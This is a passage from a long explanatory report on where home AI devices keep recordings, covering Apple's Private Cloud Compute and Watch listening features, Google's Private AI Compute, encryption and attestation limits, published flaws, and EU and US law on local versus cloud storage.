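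The changes can reveal something about the data. In some experiments, researchers have reconstructed training images from them. A company can reduce this risk by combining the changes from many devices before anyone can see them individually, and by adding random noise, though too much noise makes the model worse. Devices may also need to keep recordings longer for training, which is a disadvantage if the main worry is that another person in the house will access them.

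### Apple's listening watch

In September 2026, Apple announced features for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 that are an early test of whether people will accept continuous listening if the audio stays isolated on their own devices. One of them, Siri Recap, listens to conversations during the day and writes summaries. It's off by default, and the wearer can limit it to certain times or places.

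Siri Recap runs partly on the user's devices and partly in the cloud. The watch processes the sound in a part of its chip that the operating system, apps and Apple can't access. It then sends encrypted audio to the same kind of protected area in the iPhone, which transcribes the speech and condenses the text to less than half its length. Apple says the audio is deleted straight after processing. The condensed text goes to Private Cloud Compute, which writes the summary.

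For *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026), Cox wore a watch with a test version of the software over the Thanksgiving weekend. The watch summarised his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. Later, in a café, it summarised a barista's conversations with other customers, including details Cox hadn't consciously heard. The barista didn't know the watch was listening. Apple says the feature prioritises conversations the wearer takes part in.

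Live Rewind plays a chime when someone uses it, but Rijo's *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (2026) reported that Siri Recap gives people nearby no signal. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) found Apple's protections for the wearer's data well designed but raised concerns for everyone else within range.

In the robot survey by Mathur and colleagues, most people did not accept continuous listening even with local storage. Apple's design goes further and keeps no audio. But Cox's partner was worried about the summary of the therapy session on Cox's wrist, where he could read it, rather than a recording on a server.

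## Can a company's servers protect data as well as a device at home?

A company's servers can protect stored data almost as well as a device at home. If only the household has the encryption keys to its recordings, the company can't read them. Protecting data during processing is harder, because an AI model can't summarise a conversation or describe a video at a useful speed without access to the unencrypted data. Apple and Google have built servers that are supposed to do this work without letting anyone at the company see or keep the data. These systems offer strong protection against curious employees and most hackers, but people still have to trust the company that designs them.

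### Storing video that the company can't watch

With end-to-end encryption, a camera or home hub encrypts each clip before uploading it, and only the household's devices hold the key. The company stores the encrypted file and sends it back when the owner wants to watch. An employee or hacker who opens the file sees meaningless data. If the police demand the clip, the company can hand over only the encrypted version. If Nancy Guthrie's doorbell had used this kind of encryption, the footage left in Google's systems would have been useless to the FBI without a key from one of her devices.

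The word "encrypted", which reassured many of Zhang and colleagues' participants, doesn't guarantee any of this, because a company can keep the keys itself.

Even without the keys, the company can usually see which account a clip belongs to, when it arrived, how large it is and which internet address it came from. A motion-activated indoor camera uploads a clip when someone walks past, so the upload times alone give a rough record of when people get up and come home. A camera that keeps everything on a memory card doesn't give the company that record.

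End-to-end encryption also rules out any feature that requires the company's servers to process unencrypted video. Google's evening summaries and searchable footage depend on a model analysing the video, so they couldn't run on ordinary servers that had only encrypted clips. The household has to give up such features or use a machine at home that analyses each clip before encrypting it. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video uses a home hub for this, so it can still tell a person from a passing car. But the hub handles unencrypted video and runs software that Apple can update, so the household still has to trust Apple's software. Sharing is also less convenient, because anyone watching a clip needs a key. A household that loses all its keys can lose its recordings, because the company has no spare key.

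Recordings kept for years also need encryption that stays secure for years, because someone who copies encrypted clips today can keep them until there is a way to read them. This risk doesn't apply to clips that never left the house.

### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple's private cloud system handles requests that are too difficult for the models on its devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that ordinary end-to-end encryption doesn't work here because it protects people partly by preventing the service from computing on their data, which a language model has to do. Apple instead encrypts the request from the user's device to the server that runs the model, and tries to make that server as closed to outsiders as an iPhone.

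A mother might ask her iPhone to summarise a long email about her son's hospital appointment. Apple wants to check that the request comes from an eligible device without finding out whose device it is. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. The phone identifies itself to an Apple service, which issues a long-lasting token. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens at a separate service, and later attaches one to each request.

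Apple signs the tokens without seeing them, using a method called an RSA blind signature. Apple publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by n. Apple chooses the three numbers so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number back. To get a signature on a token m, the phone picks a random number r and sends m × rᵉ. Apple raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The phone divides by r, leaving mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

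Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show how it works. Let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. A phone with the token 4 and the random number 2 sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The signer raises 32 to the power 7, divides by 33, and sends back the remainder, which is also 32. The phone divides this by 2 to get the signature, 16. Anyone can check the signature, because 16³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the token. The signer received only 32, and any other valid token would also have produced 32 with a different random number. When the phone later uses the token, Apple can confirm the signature but can't work out which phone asked for it.

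An internet address could still identify the phone, so the request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay operator can see the address but can't decrypt the request, while Apple's servers can decrypt the request but don't receive the address. This works as long as the two companies don't combine their information.

Before sending the email, the phone checks the server, which Apple calls a node. A security chip in the node computes a short fingerprint, or measurement, of the software running there, and the node sends the phone a signed copy. This process, called remote attestation, gives the user's device cryptographic proof of which software a server is running. The phone then looks for the fingerprint in a public log of software releases. Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove any without detection. If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so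 that only a small group of nodes can read it, which means a single compromised node could decrypt only a small share of all requests.

A gateway checks the one-time token. A node then decrypts the email, checks the long-lasting token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. The node also encrypts its storage with random keys that it replaces at every restart, so any data left there by a bug becomes unreadable after a restart. Administrators cannot log in remotely, even during an outage, and the node can send out only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance.

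These protections don't all rest on the same foundation.

| Promise | What it mainly depends on | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the request on its way to the node | Cryptography | Stolen keys or a weakness in the encryption |
| The tokens don't identify the user | Cryptography | Extra data that links a token to a person |
| Apple doesn't receive the phone's internet address | The relay operator | The operator sharing addresses with Apple |
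| Nobody can copy the node's keys | Hardware | A successful attack on the security chip |
| The node runs software from the public log | Hardware and cryptography | A stolen attestation key |
| Leftover data on the disk becomes unreadable | Hardware and cryptography | Someone reading it before the next restart |
| The node deletes each request | Apple's software | A bug, or an update that keeps data |
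| Staff can't log in to the node | Apple's software | A flaw that gives someone remote control |

Deletion probably matters most to people who worry about recordings, and it depends on software. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has decrypted.

### What attestation can't prove

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) expresses the phone's check as a formula, where B is the software on the server, m(B) is its measurement and L is the public log:

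A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

The phone accepts the server if the attestation is genuine and the measurement is in the log. A program that saved every request could meet both conditions, because attestation certifies only which program is running. Somebody still has to examine the program to find out what it does.

Apple makes this easier than most companies do. It publishes the software for every version of the service, some of the source code, and tools for running a simulated node on a Mac. But it allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after a release enters the log, so a bad release could handle requests for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, although the log would preserve evidence that it existed. Researchers also can't compile the source code and check that the result matches Apple's program, because Apple hasn't released all the code or made its builds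 reproducible.

Attestation doesn't detect mistakes in approved software either. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Private Cloud Compute for which Apple paid a $150,000 reward. According to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw allowed an attacker to write files with the highest level of access and redirect telemetry, the technical data a system reports about its own operation. A node running a logged release with a flaw like this will still pass the phone's check.

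Outside auditors can check some things that a phone can't. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over provisioning, or preparing servers for use, in the year to 30 April 2026. The examination addresses whether the right machines enter service, but not whether a feature sends them more data than it needs. Chung and Badhe warn that attestation doesn't settle that either.

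### What researchers found inside the system

Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's Private Cloud Compute from the user's side. They reverse-engineered the programs that run on iPhones and Macs, then altered the tokens stored on their own devices to see what Apple's servers would accept. They concluded that Apple's devices follow the published protocol but found deviations in how the system uses and checks tokens.

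| Finding | What it means for privacy |
|---|---|
| An extra value connects each one-time token to the device's long-lasting token | Someone with all three could tell which requests came from the same device |
| The servers accept a one-time token from one device with a long-lasting token from another | It exposes no requests, but it contradicts Apple's documentation |
| A modified device could use a "one-time" token between two and five times | Reusing a token would link the requests, but the researchers had to restore used tokens from a backup to do it |
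| The servers don't check the signature on the long-lasting token | It exposes no requests, but it could weaken future measures against abuse |
| One device could obtain six long-lasting tokens in a row | It mainly weakens Apple's limits on use |

The connection between tokens is the most important of these for privacy. The token standard that Apple adapted, Privacy Pass, gives each token a random number called a nonce. Apple's one-time tokens use this instead:

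nonce = SHA256(long-lasting token ‖ salt)

The SHA256 function turns any data into a fixed-length fingerprint, the salt is an extra value stored with each one-time token, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Anyone with both tokens and the salt can repeat the calculation and confirm that the tokens belong together.

Apple reduces the risk by giving all three pieces only to the node that processes the request. That node also receives the long-lasting token with every request, so malicious software there could group requests by device even without the salt, though it wouldn't have a name. A question about a child's rash reveals little about who asked it, but the same device's questions about a school, a street and an employer might identify the family. Protection against this depends on the node deleting the data and on requests going to different nodes.

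The signature check shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify the system. The check is in the source code Apple published, but the researchers could replace the signature with zeros and still get an answer, as long as they supplied a valid one-time token. They concluded that the check doesn't seem to be active. Anyone who only read the code would have believed that Apple was checking every signature.

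Dittmar and colleagues also found that the model's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as they would expect if the servers kept nothing. This is weak evidence of deletion, because a server could store requests without using them in later answers. The researchers couldn't observe what happened to the data inside Apple's data centres in any of their experiments.

Dittmar and colleagues reported the flaws to Apple before publishing the study. In slides for their 30 June 2026 talk, they said that Apple had clarified its documentation but left the protocol and checks unchanged. The clarification may remove some contradictions between the documents and the service, but it doesn't change what a compromised node could link.

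### Users aren't told when the phone uses the cloud

A program on the device sends a request to Private Cloud Compute if it decides that a local model can't handle it. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple doesn't tell the user where a request is processed and offers no setting to use only local models. On a Mac running macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting happened on the device, while summarising a text or turning it into a list used the cloud. These options were in the same menu, so users had no reason to suspect that some of them would send the text to a server.

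The study overstates how much email Apple's AI features send to the cloud. It says that once a user turns them on, all their emails go to Private Cloud Compute for summarising. But its own table of features shows that Mail creates automatic preview summaries on the device and uses the cloud for the separate "Summarize" function. On that evidence, opening the inbox doesn't send every message to a server.

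Apple has since confirmed that Apple Intelligence has no local-only setting. During testing of Apple's version 27 operating systems, a product manager told someone managing an organisation's devices that they could only turn off individual features that may use the cloud. A family that wants to keep everything local therefore has to find out which features use the cloud, and the list may change with an update.

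Apple lets users export a file listing the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute, including requests from an Apple Watch. Few people are likely to check it regularly, and it only lists requests after the data has left the device. Apple can also ask for permission first. 9to5Mac reported that a prompt appears before a feature that generates shapes in Apple's office apps sends data to Google Cloud.

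For someone who wants data to stay at home, the missing setting is probably a bigger problem than the token flaws. An attacker would need access to Apple's servers to exploit the connection between tokens, but anyone who presses "Summarize" sends their text to the cloud.

### Apple's system moves into Google's data centres

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some new and more demanding features would run on Google Cloud, using processors from Intel and NVIDIA and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. The company planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

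For components that could leak data, Apple requires attestation to rely on at least two independent vendors, so breaking one company's chip shouldn't be enough to expose the data. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that using more vendors also means users must trust more firmware, attestation systems and supply chains. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote that the new platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency, but they work at Google, which helped build it. Dittmar and colleagues didn't test the platform because they finished their measurements in March 2026.

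### Google's version

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for Google's own AI features. Requests pass through relays run by other companies and carry anonymous tokens. The servers process them on specially protected versions of Google's AI chips and in enclaves, which are areas of a computer isolated from the rest of the machine. The servers discard the data when the user's session ends.

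Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the reviews and a public summary (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). They did not examine the AMD technology behind some of the enclaves or the phone apps that use the system. They found that an attacker might be able to identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay, but rated this as hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from so many users makes it difficult to match a request to a person. The consultants also found flaws that could have let attackers make the service unavailable.

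The reviewers concluded that users get a high level of protection from malicious employees, and that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing data to outsiders, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". In the 2025 design, a central Google system called Borg Prime authorises servers after checking their attestations. Google's systems let only authorised servers use a particular key, and a phone trusts a server that can use it. If Google made Borg Prime authorise a server modified to copy people's data, the phone could not independently detect this.

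Apple's phones check the server's software against the public log, so it would be harder for Apple to change the servers secretly. But Apple also writes the phones' software, so it could remove this check in an update. Google could do the same.

Google has since made its system easier to verify. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that the company had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data.

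Google also plans to store data in Private AI Compute. Until now, the system has erased everything at the end of a task, which makes it a poor fit for an assistant meant to remember a household. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a lasting memory that works across a user's devices. Google would keep the encrypted memory on its servers and the keys only on the user's devices. When a model needed the memory, an enclave would decrypt it temporarily, handle the request and encrypt it again.

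This would combine end-to-end encrypted storage with protected processing, and it could suit home devices that lack the computing power to run a large model. But it would remove an advantage of the current system, whose servers keep nothing, so an attacker who breaks into one can see only the requests it is processing at the time. If the server could open a memory covering several years, a single request could expose much more.

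Home devices don't normally use protected servers yet. The NCC reviewers describe the typical user's device as a smartphone. Private AI Compute is supposed to prevent Google's human reviewers from reading conversations, but they may read some conversations with Gemini for Home, so those conversations can't have the same protection. Alexa also uses ordinary company servers.

### Attacks on protected processors

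Attestation depends on secret keys inside a processor, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of commercial chips. Side-channel attacks, for example, infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes or how it uses shared memory. They usually require the attacker to run software on the same machine, and sometimes to control its operating system.

Other attacks require physical access. An attacker who can open a server may be able to connect equipment between the processor and its memory and observe or alter the data passing between them. If this reveals an attestation key, the attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one, and a phone that relies only on that key can't detect the substitution.

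A burglar or former partner is very unlikely to get into a data centre and tamper with a server. A dishonest technician, an intelligence agency or the company itself might have the necessary access. Apple takes high-resolution images of server components during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks before a server enters service. It also tries to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

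An attacker can get physical access to a home hub much more easily than to a data centre, but a successful attack on a data centre could expose requests from many households. It may also be harder to check what a hub does with data. Apple publishes the software its server nodes run, whereas owners of eufy cameras had to rely on outside researchers to find out where the cameras were sending data.

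### Why the server can't work on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, which makes it mathematically possible for a server to run a model without decrypting the request. People then wouldn't have to trust the company to delete their data.

With the numbers from the token example, cubing 2 and 4 and keeping the remainders after dividing by 33 encrypts them as 8 and 31. A server that multiplies these encrypted numbers gets 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. Encrypting 8, the correct answer to 2 × 4, also gives 17. The server has produced the encrypted answer without receiving the original numbers.

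This simple method handles only multiplication and wouldn't be secure in practice. A language model also needs addition and more complex operations. Fully homomorphic encryption supports these, but the encrypted numbers take up far more space than the originals. In the usual methods, they also contain random noise that grows with each calculation, so the server has to keep reducing the noise before it ruins the result. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it produces, and encryption makes each one take substantially more computation.

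Anderson and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the best known methods were still "many orders of magnitude" too slow for AI. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so even four would turn a two-second wait for a reply into more than five and a half hours.

Another approach would divide the work among several companies so that none could see the data unless enough of them cooperated. Anderson and colleagues also consider this infeasible for AI. They expect practical AI to need unencrypted data for the foreseeable future, which means trusting whoever makes the hardware.

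### Would people trust a protected server?

Few studies of home devices have offered people the option of a cloud server that its operator can't read. Neither the robot survey by Mathur and colleagues nor the headset experiment by Bozkir and Kasneci included one, so they can't show whether people would see such a server as closer to a device at home or to the ordinary cloud.

Testing this would also help explain why people prefer local storage. Researchers could ask people to rate the same home camera, randomly varying whether it is described as processing video locally, on protected servers or on ordinary servers. If people mainly object to employees seeing or reusing their video, they should rate the protected servers almost as highly as local processing. If they object to video leaving the house at all, they should rate both kinds of server poorly.

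The result would depend heavily on how the protected server was explained. Some of the chatbot users Kwesi and colleagues surveyed misunderstood "local-only processing", a simpler idea. To trust a protected server, people would have to accept that their data leaves home, that a computer decrypts it, and that the company running the computer still can't read it. A shorter description such as "private cloud" might reassure people without telling them what protects their data.

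People who distrust the company may not accept any description of its protections, and some will want proof, as one participant in West and colleagues' study did. Attestation provides a kind of proof, but the owner's phone checks it using software from the same company. The owner still has to rely on researchers to examine that software and report what they find.

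## What does the law require of data kept at home and in the cloud?

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires a home AI device to keep recordings in the home. Some EU rules favour local storage by making companies justify the data they collect. In the United States, storage location matters most when the police want recordings, though a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 probably made it matter less.

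| Rule | Effect on local storage | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Favours it, because companies may collect only what they need | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| ePrivacy Directive (EU) | Favours it, because taking data off a device often needs consent | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| Data Act (EU) | Ignores it, because users can get data from either place | In force; design duties cover products new to the market since 12 September 2026 |
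| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Ignores it, but makes local devices safer | Duty to report attacks since 11 September 2026; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | Ignores it, but bans false claims about it | In force |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (US) | Favours it slightly, because the duties begin when a company collects data | In force, with stricter rules since 2025 |
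| State privacy laws (US) | Mostly regulate what companies hold | Vary by state |
| Fourth Amendment (US) | Favours it, because the home has the strongest protection | Supreme Court extended protection for some cloud data in June 2026 |

### Collecting only what a service needs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most of its duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A controller may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 25, on "data protection by design and by default", requires controllers to build these limits into their technology and default settings.

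The GDPR gives regulators an argument for local processing, but it doesn't require companies to process data at home whenever they can. If a speaker can recognise "lights off" by itself, the maker doesn't need the recording to turn off the lights. But Article 25 lets companies take cost and the state of technology into account, and a company can also define its purpose more broadly. For example, a speaker meant to understand any request may need a model too large to run on the device.

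The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave more specific advice in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). It accepted that most processing happened on remote servers but objected to services that kept data until the user asked for deletion. It wanted companies that discovered an accidental recording to delete it unless they had a valid legal basis for each use. It also said that assistants should, where possible, filter out background noise and other people's voices.

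The draft version went further on voiceprints, which identify people by their voices. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* (2021) explains that the EDPB wanted companies to store them on the user's device, not on a remote server. Amazon stores its acoustic models of users' voices in the cloud.

These guidelines aren't law, but the regulators who agreed on them also enforce the GDPR. There is still room for dispute. For example, Google lets Gemini for Home users keep their history with no automatic deletion, and could argue that those users want the service to keep it.

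### Who is responsible for data that stays at home?

The GDPR doesn't apply to people engaged in "purely personal or household" activities, so a family that stores camera footage on a hub and watches it at home doesn't have to give visitors a privacy notice. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption didn't cover a Czech man's home security camera, because it also filmed the public street.

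The GDPR's household exemption covers the family but not the manufacturer. A company that sells a camera with a memory card and never receives any footage usually isn't a controller, so the GDPR only encourages it to design for privacy. If the camera sends the company preview images or error reports containing personal data, the company is normally responsible for those, even though the full recordings stay at home.

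A harder case is a device that profiles the household for the company's benefit, perhaps to choose advertisements, but keeps the profile on the device. The company could still be a controller. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that an organisation can share responsibility for data it has no access to, in a case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door.

Local storage can leave bystanders with fewer legal rights. A guest whose recorded voice reaches a company's servers can ask the company to delete the recording, although she may struggle to prove that the voice is hers. If the recording stays on her friend's hub, fewer people can hear it, but she usually can't use the GDPR to make her friend delete it.

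### Taking data off a device

The ePrivacy Directive applies to speakers and cameras as well as websites. Under Article 5(3), a company needs consent to store information on a user's equipment or read information from it, with exceptions for transmitting communications and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. The EDPB concluded that carrying out a spoken request needs no consent under this rule, but that accessing the data for any other purpose does.

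This could affect a feature like Alexa's Local Voice Control, which uploads the recording after turning on the light. In the EU, a company would find it hard to argue that it still needed the recording to carry out the request, so it would probably need consent for the upload.

The ePrivacy Directive's consent rule covers any device with a network interface, even when the device is offline, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on scope of ePrivacy Directive*. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU “Cookie” Notice and Consent* explains that the rule applies to certain kinds of local processing where information leaves the device, so a company doesn't need consent for everything the device does by itself. The rule therefore treats a camera that counts the people in a room for its own use differently from one that sends the count to its maker.

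Both laws may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending several data laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would have moved the rule on accessing devices into the GDPR where personal data are involved, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wanted to keep a single rule in the ePrivacy Directive for all information on a device, arguing that this prevents harm at the point of access and avoids disputes about which data count as personal.

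On 21 October 2026, the EU's member governments agreed a negotiating position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. They rejected the move to the GDPR and listed six purposes that need no consent (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). These include providing a service, measuring audiences and keeping the user's device secure (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A maker of home devices might use the security exemption to justify collecting diagnostic data.

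The governments also want the GDPR to state that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of consent, when they use personal data to develop and run AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that many companies already do this, but that its legality is disputed. The change would mostly affect recordings already on a company's servers. The separate rule on access could continue to require consent for data still on a device.

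None of these amendments is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and cannot negotiate with the governments until it does. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

### Getting access to the data and keeping them secure

The Data Act requires a company that holds data generated by a connected product to make the data available to the user free of charge, and to send the data to another company if the user asks. For products new to the market since 12 September 2026, makers must also provide direct access, through the device itself or a server, where this is relevant and technically feasible.

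This could help someone run a home hub with devices from several makers. But the Act doesn't stop a maker from keeping its own copy, and it's unclear which recordings the Act covers. It applies to a voice assistant only when the assistant interacts with a connected product or a related service, so a command to a lamp is more likely to be covered than a question about history. The Act's explanatory text also excludes content that people record or play, so it's unclear whether camera footage is covered. People can still request their personal data under the GDPR. Rijo reports that the governments' October text would also amend the Data Act, after Germany insisted on stronger protection for trade secrets.

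The Cyber Resilience Act addresses one of the main weaknesses of local devices, the risk that security updates will stop. Makers will have to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. Where possible, security updates must install automatically by default, and the owner must be able to opt out. Makers must also protect stored data, for example with encryption, and let users permanently delete their data and settings.

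The Act treats smart home assistants, security cameras and baby monitors as "important" products, which face stricter checks. It also covers the maker's servers if the product needs them for one of its functions, so the maker can't avoid the security duties by moving data to the cloud. Most of these rules apply from December 2027, so a camera that someone buys this month may never have to meet them.

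### Promises, children and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. A company may send every recording to the cloud if it is honest about it and doesn't treat customers unfairly. If it advertises local storage and uploads the footage anyway, the FTC can sue. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has also broken a specific rule that carries penalties.

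The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), for example, requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13, if their service is aimed at children or they know the user is a child. A recording of the child's voice counts as personal information. A company may process a voice request without consent if it uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately afterwards.

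The FTC tightened its children's online privacy rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they can't keep it indefinitely. Voiceprints also count as personal information. These duties generally don't apply to a toy that stores a child's voice on the toy itself and sends nothing to a company.

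About twenty states have general privacy laws, which typically let residents see and delete the data a company holds about them. Maryland's is stricter than most because it limits collection to what a company reasonably needs for the product or service the person requested. These laws have little effect on a device maker that never receives the recordings.

Illinois has a separate law on biometric data, and courts there have considered whether a company "possesses" data stored on a customer's device. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), a state appeals court ruled that Apple didn't possess or collect the face and fingerprint data users stored on their own phones. But in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a federal court allowed a similar claim about face recognition in Apple's Photos app to proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Apple's software controlled the data. A home camera that recognises faces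 and updates itself could raise the same question.

### Searching a home or asking a company

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search a home. To get one, they must convince a judge that they will probably find evidence, and specify what they want to search.

Records held by companies have had less protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialled, because they had given this information voluntarily to a company. Under this "third-party doctrine", the Constitution could protect a clip on a home hub but not the same clip on the maker's server.

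The US Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled that police conducted a search when they obtained a week of location records from a phone company. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended that reasoning to location data that Google had stored. Police investigating a robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a particular time. The Court ruled that obtaining even two hours of a person's location history is a search.

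The decision was 6–3, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records*. Several of the majority's reasons could apply to home recordings. The majority said that location history reveals a great deal about private life, and that using a phone service doesn't mean people want the company to look at their data. It also compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even if they are on Google's servers.

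A video of someone's living room seems at least as private as a record of where he parked. But *Chatrie* was about phones, which the Court considers indispensable to modern life. Prosecutors could argue that nobody needs a smart speaker and that anyone who buys one has chosen to share what it records. The government made a similar argument about location history, which users had to switch on, and lost. The majority thought it unworkable to decide people's rights one app at a time. Home recordings are therefore likely to be protected, but lower courts still have to decide.

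*Chatrie* also illustrates how moving data out of the cloud affects police work. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, it moved location history from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Police can still search a suspect's phone, but when they have no suspect, they can no longer find out from Google who was near a crime scene. If home cameras stored footage only locally, police would likewise have to approach each household on a street instead of sending one request to the cameras' maker.

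### When police want a week of recordings

Suppose detectives are investigating an assault in a flat that Maya shares with a friend. Maya isn't a suspect, but the detectives want seven days of recordings from the camera and speaker in her living room. At first, all the recordings are on a hub in her cupboard.

In the United States, the detectives would normally get a warrant that covers the flat and the data on the hub. Maya would probably find out when they arrived. They wouldn't need a warrant if she agreed to hand over the recordings. Her flatmate could also let them search shared areas, but under *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the flatmate's consent wouldn't make the evidence usable against Maya if she was there and refused. If the hub was encrypted, the detectives might need her password, and courts disagree about when police can force someone to reveal a password.

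According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court ruled in *Case v. Montana* (2026) that police may enter a home without a warrant if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. But entering to help an injured person doesn't automatically allow officers to copy a week of video.

If the maker had the recordings, the detectives would send it a warrant and might never visit the flat. A court could also order the company not to tell Maya. Under the federal Stored Communications Act, a company may voluntarily give police the recordings if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Amazon told a US senator in 2022 that Ring had provided footage this way 11 times that year. Maya's hub keeps its recordings at home, so its maker would have none to give.

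In the EU, each country has its own rules on searching homes, within limits set by human rights law. A 2024 Court of Justice ruling, *Landeck*, adds protection for data on a phone. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent authority must approve police access in advance, and the police must tell the person once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation. A home hub holding a week of family conversations would raise much the same privacy concerns, though the case didn't involve one.

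If the maker had the recordings, the authorities might well need to get them from a company in another EU country. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge in one participating country directly order a service provider in another to produce data. A judge can generally demand the content of recordings only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. The company has 10 days to respond, or 8 hours in an emergency. The authorities must tell Maya, but they can delay this. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so it applies more clearly to a cloud camera subscription than to a voice assistant.

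In both systems, police will usually need a judge's approval to get the recordings, wherever they are stored. But Maya is more likely to know about the search and be able to challenge it if she keeps them at home.

### Requiring a local mode

A law could require basic functions, such as switching on lights or recording to a memory card, to work without the maker's servers. In 2024, a coalition that included Consumer Reports asked the FTC for guidance that would keep products' core functions working if the internet connection failed or the maker ended support. The coalition was mainly concerned that devices become useless too soon, but the same requirement would also help people who want their data to stay at home.

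Devices can already process simple commands locally, and Thalhammer and colleagues' prototype camera could record offline. To require a local mode for basic functions, lawmakers would have to decide which functions are basic and update the list as devices change. They would also have to ban later uploads, or a feature like Local Voice Control might satisfy the law without keeping the recordings at home. Makers would pass on some of the cost of supporting two modes to customers who never use the local one. There is no good evidence yet from a comparable mandate for speakers or cameras.

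### Banning the withdrawal of local features

A narrower law would stop companies from removing a local option after people have bought the device, as Amazon did in 2025. Customers could then rely on that option when choosing a product. Existing law offers only partial protection. A 2019 EU directive lets consumers cancel a digital service if the company makes it significantly worse, but it generally doesn't cover software that comes as part of a device.

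In the United States, the FTC could treat some withdrawals as unfair. In 2016, it investigated after Nest shut down the servers for Revolv, a smart home hub. FTC staff were concerned that customers wouldn't expect their hubs to stop working, but closed the case without action, partly because few hubs had been sold and Nest was offering refunds. A case over the loss of one privacy setting would be harder to make, because the harm is less obvious than when the whole device stops working.

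A strict ban could discourage companies from offering local features, because they would have to maintain those features for years. It would also need an exception for features with serious security flaws. A guaranteed minimum period, stated before purchase, would reduce both problems. Shoppers often can't find out even how long a device will receive updates. FTC staff checked the web pages for 184 smart products in 2024 and found no update period for nearly 89% of them.

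### Showing storage location on labels

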